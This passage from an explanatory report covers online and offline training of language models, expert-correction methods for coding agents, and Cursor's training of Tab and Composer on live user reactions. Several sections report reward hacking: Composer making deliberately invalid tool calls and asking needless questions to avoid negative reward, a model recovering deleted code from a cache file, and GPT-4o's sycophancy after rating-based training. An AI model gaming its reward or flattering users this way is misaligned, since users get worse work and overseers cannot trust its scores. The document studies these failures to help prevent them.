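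The calculation needs only the model's probabilities for answers already in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to write any answers during training. This is *offline* training, and it resembles behaviour cloning in that the model gets no feedback on the answers it would write after being updated. In *online* training, the current model writes the answers, and a reward model or some other judge ranks them.

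### Same judgements, different answers

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using the same preference data and the same loss function, a close relative of DPO's. They trained the offline policy directly on the recorded pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a preference model on those pairs, then used it to rank answers the policy had just written. The online policy therefore had no extra information about what the judge preferred, yet its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. It was also generally better at the same distance from the starting model. Its lead was largest for summarising and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and general chat.

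The researchers then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the pairs from the online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| The online method has a more accurate judge | Compare each policy's accuracy at judging with the quality of its answers | The preference model judged better, but policies that judged better did not write better |
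| The loss function handles rejected answers badly | Train only on the better answer in each pair | A gap remained, except on general chat |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed, but slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative because it changed only the order of the pairs. In the online run, each pair came from the current policy, so the ranking applied to answers it was likely to write. In random order, many pairs came from earlier or later versions of the policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers can be slightly out of date.

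Offline training also unexpectedly made the winning answers in the dataset less likely, and the losing ones even less likely. This lowers the loss, but the probability taken from both has to go to other answers, which nobody has judged. Of the changes Tang and colleagues made to the offline data, the most helpful was having the starting model write at least one answer in each pair, so that training began with something close to on-policy data.

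Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the separate judge matters more than this suggests. In their experiments, a separate preference model predicted the true preferences more accurately than a DPO policy trained on the same data. They used the preference model's predictions to improve offline training. If it gave the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, for example, they trained the policy to treat the choice as close.

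The better judge raised the average win rate from 63% for ordinary DPO to 68%, without any fresh answers. Three rounds of training on fresh answers reached 73% but took 2.7 hours instead of 1.6. The better judge therefore accounted for about half of the advantage of training on fresh answers. Some of the other half probably came from the answers themselves, although the experiment did not completely separate the two effects.

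A bad judge can make on-policy training harmful. When Zhang and colleagues flipped each preference label with a probability of 45%, the policy that trained on its own answers got worse in every round and ended with a win rate of 11%, compared with 38% for ordinary offline DPO. Labels that noisy are nearly random, and with 30% noise, training on fresh answers still gave better results than ordinary DPO. But the expert in DAgger is usually reliable, while a language model trained this way depends on a judge that may be wrong about the very answers the model has just learned to write.

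### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers written by a separate copy of the model. They varied the age of the answers by updating that copy at every training step, at longer intervals (called *semi-online* training), or never.

The researchers trained separate models to follow general instructions and to solve mathematics problems. For general instructions, a fixed reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers tested the trained model on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares its answers with reference answers. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, and the researchers tested the trained model on a set of problems called Math500.

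| Updates to the writing copy | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | Training too unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

On AlpacaEval, updating every 10 steps gave 95% of the improvement that fully online training gave over offline training. On Math500, the differences between the three updated versions are small enough to be due to chance. Slightly outdated answers can therefore be good enough. This makes training easier to organise, because many computers can generate answers in parallel between updates and the learning copy does not have to wait for them at every step.

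How old the answers can be depends on the task and the settings. An interval of 100 steps worked for mathematics but not for general instructions. This may be because a program that checks answers does not go out of date as a reward model does. The difference could also come from the instruction task's different training settings or its small set of 1,000 prompts, which the model went through about every 32 steps.

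Lanchantin and colleagues generated new answers during training but did not update the reward model. The reward model favoured long answers, so the language model's answers generally grew longer during online training, and the researchers had to adjust for length when choosing which version to keep. Online training on general instructions alone also reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on general instructions and maths together raised it to 57.3%, so the drop was due to what the reward covered rather than the use of new answers.

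### When other models' answers teach more

Fresh answers also have the advantage of improving along with the policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this in a simplified mathematical model. It proves that a learner restricted to the starting model's answers can need exponentially more data than one that keeps sampling from its latest version, because the starting model may almost never produce a good answer. The result is compatible with the theory of offline imitation, where the recordings come from an expert and so already show good behaviour.

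Training on a model's own answers may not work best when the offline preference data comes from better models. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models either on their own answers or on answers from a public dataset, with the same judge ranking both. Llama-3's AlpacaEval score rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers, but only to 27.7% with the dataset. The score of Zephyr, a weaker model, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own answers and to 20.8% with the dataset. Phi-2, which is weaker still, got slightly worse after training on its own answers.

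If both of a model's answers are poor, training it to prefer the better one teaches it little about what a good answer looks like. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied answers from other sources, and benefits from its own once it has learned roughly which answers the judge prefers. Zephyr's results fit this account. After one round of training on the dataset, a second round on the model's own answers added 12.5 points, while more training on the dataset added only 3.

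They also propose a simple test for choosing between the model's own answers and those in the dataset. The judge compares the two sets, and the model trains on whichever wins more often. With DPO, this picked the more useful data in eight of nine cases. But the order of training can matter in ways the test does not predict. With a different training method, Llama-3's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own answers after the dataset.

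Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. When they kept the rejected answers equally bad and improved the chosen ones, the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best chosen answers and varied the rejected ones, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. Mixing in 10% of pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the score by 4.9 points when the chosen answers were good and by 1.9 points when they were poor.

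A model's own answers show which mistakes it makes, but the model also needs better answers to learn from. In DAgger, an expert always provides these, while in preference training they may have to come from another model or a person if the model being trained cannot yet write them.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that better recorded answers did not help, but both answers in each of their pairs came from the same advanced policy. The pairs contained few of the starting model's own mistakes, and the two answers may have been too similar to teach the model much.

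### What a bad practice answer costs

In all the language-model experiments above, a program scored the answers and nobody acted on them. The models could write anything but controlled almost nothing else. Nobody had to be ready to take over partway through an answer, because a bad answer could be discarded just as easily once it was finished. Waiting until the models were reliable before collecting their answers would have improved safety little and excluded the data in which their mistakes were most common.

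When people judge the outputs, the main cost is their time. In the 2017 experiments, a typical comparison took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Long written answers take longer to compare, and some may be unpleasant to read.

The more serious risk comes after training, when a model that has learned to exploit its reward model starts answering real users. Developers can guard against this by saving *checkpoints*, copies of the model from different points in training, and releasing one from before its answers got worse. This works only if they can detect the decline. If they choose the checkpoint using the reward model that caused the problem, they may pick one with the same fault, so the final check needs people or an independent judge.

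Even careful human judges may miss subtle faults. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex. They suggest that AI systems could help by explaining why one answer is better, with a person checking the explanation. Computer code is already hard to judge, because a program can look correct to an experienced reader and still fail when run.

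## Correcting software agents on their own attempts

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and reads the result. To fix a bug, it may search a project's files, edit one, run the tests and edit again, for 80 turns or more. At every turn, its input includes its earlier messages, the commands it ran and their output. If it settles on the wrong file at turn 5, its input at turn 6 includes its mistaken explanation, and it may also have damaged the program. Like the car near the kerb, it is now in a situation that an expert would rarely have reached.

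### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

A model can become less accurate just from reading its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

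The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less often the models did the next addition correctly, judged on that addition alone. Larger models were just as vulnerable. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected, but reasoning does not undo a bad edit already in a file.

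In software work, the learner's situation also drifts away from the expert's. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) took an expert model and two learners trained to imitate it, and ran each model 50 times on ten bugs. They converted the record of each run into numbers that represent its content. The learners' records diverged from the expert's most sharply between turns 10 and 30, and the gap kept growing after that.

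### Handing over partway through

The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose, on-policy expert corrections, has four steps:

1. A program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The learner works on a bug until that turn, then a stronger model takes over and finishes the job.
3. The project's tests check the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. The learner trains to copy the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the input as context, but it does not train to repeat them.

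In one run, the learner had to fix a bug in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. YamlLint wrongly rejected a list of files to ignore. The learner spent 29 turns rereading the same few files without finding the fault. The expert then took over, read the rest of one file, and fixed the two places that accepted only a single piece of text. The expert's own runs probably wouldn't show how to get out of such a loop.

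The researchers tested two learners, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both already trained on expert runs. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where a fix counts only if it passes tests that the agent cannot see. The table gives the results for the larger learner, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert.

| Further training | Problems solved |
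|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Handover data, also copying the learner's own turns | 31.8% |
| Handover data, keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

A model trained on an equal mixture of handover and expert runs solved 23 more problems than one trained on expert runs alone, with about 2,000 runs in each case. The comparison with earlier work is less clear, because a published model of the same size, trained on about 5,000 expert runs, scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it but 40.2% in its developers' report. The smaller learner reached 20.8%, compared with 15.2% for a published model trained on fewer runs.

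Training the larger learner to copy its own turns removed nearly all the benefit, and training it only on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. A run can pass the tests after 20 useless steps, and a learner that copies the whole run also learns the useless steps. The researchers therefore removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These runs made up under 4% of the larger learner's data, yet keeping them lowered its score by 3.6 percentage points. When they were kept in the smaller learner's data, it scored 11% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems, compared with 13.3% before any further training.

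Later handovers seemed slightly better. Training on handovers at turns 16 to 30 gave a score of 32.6%, compared with 31% for turns 0 to 6, but the difference is only eight problems.

DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this method. It requires the correct action for every situation the current learner reaches, and here the expert provides none for the turns before the handover. The expert's first action responds to a situation the learner created, but its later actions respond increasingly to the results of its own earlier ones. The learner's part of the data also goes out of date as training changes the learner, although repeating the handovers with the new version would help.

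In return, the researchers get finished runs they can test. In DAgger, the learner may still take its own action after the expert has suggested a better one, so the final test result does not show whether the suggestion would have worked.

### A correction at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* follows the original algorithm more closely. As in DAgger, the expert labels every turn, and beta sets how often the expert's action takes effect instead of the learner's. The researchers ran five rounds of 512 tasks each and kept only the runs that ended with a submitted fix, whether or not the fix passed the tests.

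The learners had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the expert had 30 billion. The researchers compared the method with three others:

- Behaviour cloning used 684 successful expert runs.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, a method in which the learner attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average.
- *On-policy distillation* let the learner act alone while the expert scored every token it wrote.

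The researchers also tried a single handover after up to 40 turns, with the expert labelling both the learner's turns and its own. The scores are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems they could get to run.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
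| Single handover, every turn labelled | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores are not comparable with those of Lauffer and colleagues, who used different models and different agent software.

Cloning's lower score does not seem to be due to its having fewer runs to learn from. With equal amounts of training data, the smaller learner solved 26% of a 100-problem subset after turn-by-turn mixing and at most 20% after cloning. The researchers also measured how far the learner's token probabilities were from the expert's in situations the learner reached by itself. With cloning, the distance fell at first, then rose by about a quarter as training continued, while with mixing it stayed low. This is what one would expect if cloning left the learner unprepared for its own mistakes.

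However, the learner made at most about 40% of the decisions, because beta started at 1, fell to 0.6 by the third round and stayed there. At that rate, the learner would make every decision in a given stretch of ten turns about once in 9,500 times. Unlike DAgger, this version also trained each round on new data alone. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover it, because beta stayed so high.

The single-handover variant scored lower than mixing, even though the learner acted alone for longer stretches and the expert labelled them. If only time in purely on-policy situations mattered, the variant should have scored higher. Frequent help may have kept weak learners from wasting whole runs, as the expert's occasional moves did when Mario was stuck at a wall. The difference is only 12 or 13 problems for each learner, so some of it may be chance.

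### Many corrections or a single verdict

Reinforcement learning did poorly in that experiment partly because it had little to learn from. A test result shows whether a run succeeded, but not which of its 50 commands was the mistake. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess without a coach, knowing only who won each game. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the run, while an expert that scores every token gives thousands of smaller judgements.

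GRPO also learns nothing from a task when all the attempts fail, because none is better than the average. The 8-billion-parameter learner initially solved 7.7% of SWE-bench Verified. If every training task were that hard, all eight attempts would fail about 53% of the time. If some tasks were easier and others harder, with the same average success rate, all eight would fail more often.

But the comparison was not a strong test of reinforcement learning, which used only 293 tasks while the other methods used 2,338. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised three software agents' average success rates on their training tasks by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The observed success rate still fell on 30% of those tasks, though some of these declines may be noise.

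Scoring a learner's actions is also different from showing it better ones. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in a text-based game of household tasks, such as heating an egg. More than half of the failed runs contained an action that moved the agent further from its goal, typically 8 to 12 turns into a run limited to 30. The researchers replayed 72 such failures by one model, starting from the first of these mistakes. The model succeeded 8% of the time without help and 59% when a program supplied the right action at that point. When they left the mistake in place and corrected only the next two turns, it succeeded 58% of the time.

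Most of these mistakes were therefore recoverable, but ordinary on-policy distillation did little to teach the learner to recover from them. It cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but the failure rate after such a mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The learner gave the right action a probability of less than 1%, so it almost never wrote that action for the expert to score. He and colleagues added training on recovery actions that the expert specified. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised a learner's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation. DAgger avoids the problem because the expert writes the correct action.

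Token-by-token scores can also miss a failure to finish the task, which a test result captures. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) found that an expert scoring one token at a time tolerates delay, because one more search always looks reasonable by itself. A learner trained on those scores ran out of turns in at least a third of its runs in three simulated environments, and reinforcement learning would have given those runs no reward.

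Zhao and Yu argue against the usual explanation that the expert's judgement fails in situations it would never have reached. When they let the expert take over from the learner's most unusual situations, it succeeded more often than the learner had. The improvement was modest, from 40% to 44% in one environment and from 6% to 10% in another, so unfamiliar situations may still be part of the problem. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual explanation and describes excluding the later parts of long runs from training when the two models diverge.

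Expert corrections are also hard to get when the learner is already among the best models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a failed program returns error messages and failing tests, which are more informative than a simple "fail" and require no expert. Learners can also surpass an expert by combining corrections with reinforcement learning. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a learner that initially solved 195 of 688 software problems solved 208 after this combined training, while its expert solved 192.

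### Research agents trained offline

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue against continual practice in *OffSeeker*. OffSeeker is an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Similar agents often train by online reinforcement learning, making new attempts as their policy changes. When the researchers tried this, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked exceeding the limits set by outside services.

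OffSeeker learned first from 33,000 runs by stronger models and then through DPO, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse outputs. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it scored 47.6% after the first stage and 51.5% after DPO. Across six benchmarks, DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. Most of OffSeeker's ability therefore seems to have come from the base model and the stronger models' runs.

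However, OffSeeker's DPO pairs came from the learner's own attempts. After the first stage, the researchers had the model try each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. The attempts were on-policy when DPO began but became less so as the model changed. OffSeeker is evidence that an agent can improve without continual interaction, but it still learned from data it generated itself.

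Zhou and colleagues report a search cost of zero for their training, but that excludes the cost of collecting the data. The pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. If each attempt made 11 tool calls and every call was a paid search, the searches would cost over $200 at the price the researchers use. Eleven calls is roughly the average for a stronger model on a sample of the tasks. A more certain advantage is that the researchers can reuse the saved attempts in any number of training runs without searching again.

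Online training can also achieve more. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that used it, beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, online reinforcement learning raised the score of a larger agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but the score of a smaller one, DeepDive, fell from 15.7% to 15.1%.

Better demonstrations may be another substitute. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compared ways of constructing expert runs for software agents to copy. Agents trained with its method scored up to 10.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than those trained with the alternatives. That is more than the gain from handovers, although the studies used different models and data.

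### What a sandbox leaves out

Software agents can practise freely because they work in a sandbox. A mistyped command returns an error message, and an edit that breaks the program affects only a temporary copy. Nobody has to stand by to take over, because a run stops at its turn limit and the researchers can delete everything it changed. They can also return to the moment of a mistake and try a different action from there, which is impossible with a car. To do this, He and colleagues replayed all the earlier actions in a fresh copy.

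Sandboxed practice still requires computing time and the work of building the sandboxes. It is much closer to real use than a driving simulator is to real driving, because the files, commands and error messages are real. For finding and fixing bugs in a self-contained project, it is probably a good substitute for practice on a customer's computer.

A sandbox is a worse substitute when the work involves other people's systems. A real coding agent may have access to a company's live database or be able to publish a new version of a program that thousands of others depend on. Developers can imitate these systems in a sandbox, but the imitations will lack any connections nobody thought to copy. OffSeeker's searches went to the live web, where heavy use can affect services other people rely on.

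Some actions are also irreversible outside the sandbox, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. In training, the same command results in at most one failed run, and if the tests check only the original bug, the run may still pass. Unless developers add a penalty for such actions, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid them. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* recommends limiting the tools an agent can use and having a person review its changes before they enter a project.

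The benchmarks also leave out the person who wants the bug fixed. The YamlLint task came with a full description of the fault and the expected behaviour, and tests checked the fix. A real programmer may describe the problem badly, change her mind, or reject a working fix because she finds the code hard to maintain. Developers can simulate her with another language model, but the agent then learns from that model's predictions of what she would accept.

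## Coding models trained on live users

The code-editor company Cursor trained two models on its customers' reactions instead of simulating a programmer. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Composer is a coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor used real customers because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

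Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes distinguish even a simulated computer from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training as a result. Training on live use avoids both problems, but the model then makes its mistakes in customers' projects.

### What Tab learns from a keystroke

Every typed character or cursor movement triggers a request to Tab, which handles more than 400 million of them a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

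0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, a type of reinforcement learning based on the formula

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log policy(suggestion))

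A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's weights. The average on the right must cover suggestions made by the policy being trained, so the data have to be on-policy. Suppose the current checkpoint suggests edit X in half of similar situations and edit Y in 1% of them, and users keep rejecting X. Training then moves the model towards Y. The old log contains hardly any reactions to Y, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint to find out whether users want Y. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

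The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before, with fewer useless ones.

A filter might have achieved some of this without retraining Tab. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, that scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid those below 15%. A perfect filter, hiding only suggestions that users would have rejected, could have cut Tab's suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 27%. Real filters also hide some good suggestions, so Cursor's method probably did better, but the company has not published a comparison.

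### Composer's five-hour cycle

Training Composer on live use has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software turns the customers' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they measure.
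5. If it passes, Cursor deploys it and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Customers usually respond within an hour of an edit, so each update can use reactions to the checkpoint it changes. If the cycle took a week, Cursor would have to wait a week between updates or keep training on reactions to an older version. The experiments on preference training found that slightly old data can be good enough, but Jackson and colleagues report that these rewards are noisy even when the data are on-policy, and that off-policy training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

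Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a starting rate of 80% for edits that stayed would rise to 81.8%, and a starting rate of 10% for dissatisfied messages would fall to 9.7%. Cursor does not give the actual starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error.

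An A/B test is better evidence than Tesla's comparison of crash rates, because customers do not decide when to use the new version. But its metrics are weak measures of some kinds of quality. A programmer may keep a mediocre edit because fixing it isn't worth the effort, or keep a faulty one because the bug has not caused a problem yet. Faster replies may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

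Most of Composer's ability seems to come from training other than on live users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Together these raised an existing open model's score from 36.0% to 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by the company's engineers. The gain is not directly comparable with the A/B results, but it suggests that live training mainly refines an agent that can already do the work.

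CursorBench also reproduces some of the difficulty of working with real users. Its typical request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks in the report, and its typical solution changes 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. Cursor separately tests whether a model edits code when the user only asked a question, and how well it handles interruptions. Such tests can replace live users for behaviours that the engineers have thought to test.

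### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two faults in its live reward. One was that Cursor initially discarded every example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training. As training makes failed attempts less likely, some of their probability can shift to broken calls, much as offline preference training can shift probability to unjudged answers. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

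The other fault concerned editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to avoid losing points for risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

This was harder to fix than the broken calls, because asking a question is sometimes the right response. Tab also earns zero when it makes no suggestion, but that restraint is useful because the programmer never asked for one. A Composer user has asked for work, and scoring zero for inaction can encourage the agent to avoid doing it. Avoiding risky edits could even raise the share of edits that stay in a project, so that share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent edits.

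### Users as a check on cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit the reward unnoticed in live use than in a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. Real users want working software and are less forgiving, so each exploit helps reveal a flaw in the reward.

This is plausible for faults that users can see. A programmer whose application crashes will probably complain, even if the code would have passed a weak set of tests. But her complaint helps only if it reaches the training system. Programmers presumably disliked the broken tool calls, yet Cursor was discarding those examples. When Composer asked too many questions, the reward favoured the behaviour, and engineers caught it only by watching a different metric. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but it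 does not when the model can exploit it.

Engineers can also catch exploits without involving customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind of practice task in which an agent removes a feature from a project and the model in training has to rebuild it. On one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. On another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor found both exploits with automated monitoring tools.

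Composer 2.5's training also corrected bad tool calls in simulation. If the model called a tool that did not exist, the training software could insert a reminder of the available tools at that point and measure how the model's probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. Training can find and correct this sort of error without customers, whose reactions are more useful for judging when the model asks too many questions or whether an edit did more than they wanted.

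With frequent updates, a fault can also grow too slowly for any single test to catch. Suppose each checkpoint edits 0.5% less often than the last, and the tests allow a drop of 2%. Every checkpoint passes, but after 30 updates, or a little over six days, the agent edits 14% less often than it did at the start. Engineers can guard against this by comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

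### When users liked the fault

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

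The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

A rating records what someone thinks of an answer soon after reading it. If a woman asks whether to put her savings into a weak business plan, she may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up that afternoon, and the business may fail a year later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

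Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. But its A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to win approval could be expected to do well on them. Fresher data would not have solved the problem, because the users were already reacting to the new model's own answers.

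OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time but had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good, and to consider trials with volunteers before releasing a model.

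Programmers are better able than most ChatGPT users to check whether a response deserves their approval, because they can run the code. But they can still be pleased with a program that contains a security hole, and may not discover the hole for months. Even a fault that took two days to become obvious, as GPT-4o's did, could persist through nine more Composer checkpoints.

### Whose data and whose risk

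Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a customer's code, prompts and editing actions only if she has turned off Privacy Mode. Users choose the setting when they create an account, although Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, describes allowing training by accident. For teams, Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off.

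Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, people with consumer accounts can choose whether to allow training, while its general policy is not to train on commercial customers' code.

These settings affect what the model learns as well as who has consented. Cursor's rewards probably come mostly from individuals, whose projects may be quite unlike a large bank's code. A model tuned to their reactions could serve the bank less well, which would be another case of distribution shift. Cursor wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations, but using live rewards for this would require those organisations to share their data.

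A programmer who uses Privacy Mode to keep her data out of training may still be affected by a bad update, because she receives the next checkpoint too. With Tab the harm is small, since she can ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing. A bad edit from Composer may waste an hour, though she can usually restore an earlier version of the file. An irreversible command that would be harmless in a sandbox could do her far more harm.

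The developer using the model also supervises it, as a Tesla customer supervises the car. If she misses a mistake, it may reach people who use her software and never agreed to take part in the model's training.

### After the SpaceX purchase

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By 1 December it had renamed the editor Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Customers can still choose rivals' models instead of SpaceX's own. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI dropped its plan to withdraw its models from the editor.

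The policy on training did not change under the new owner. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in the version dated 3 September. But the data now help train models for much more than coding. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the model, built jointly with SpaceXAI, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with coding agents. Recordings of people working with earlier models are off-policy for Grok, so it can learn from them how programmers work, but not how they react to its own mistakes.

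Some Cursor employees worried about where the data went. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. The investigation does not establish that SpaceX trained on confidential data, but it shows why a customer's permission may mean something different once another company owns the editor.

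The joint training also damaged one of Cursor's safeguards, CursorBench, which was among the tests that Composer's live checkpoints had to pass. An old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor removed the data for future models and began a larger revision of CursorBench.

It is unclear whether Cursor still trains models on rewards from live users. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describe other kinds of training and don't mention live rewards. Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning, for example, was weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor could still be using live rewards without saying so, perhaps for its smaller Composer models.

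Longer tasks would make live training harder. If an agent works for six hours before the programmer looks at the result, Cursor, on a five-hour cycle, will already have replaced the checkpoint that did the work. It could wait for her feedback and update less often, or train on feedback about an older version. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished results. The programmer will also have six hours of changes to check and perhaps undo.

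## Releasing AI agents in stages

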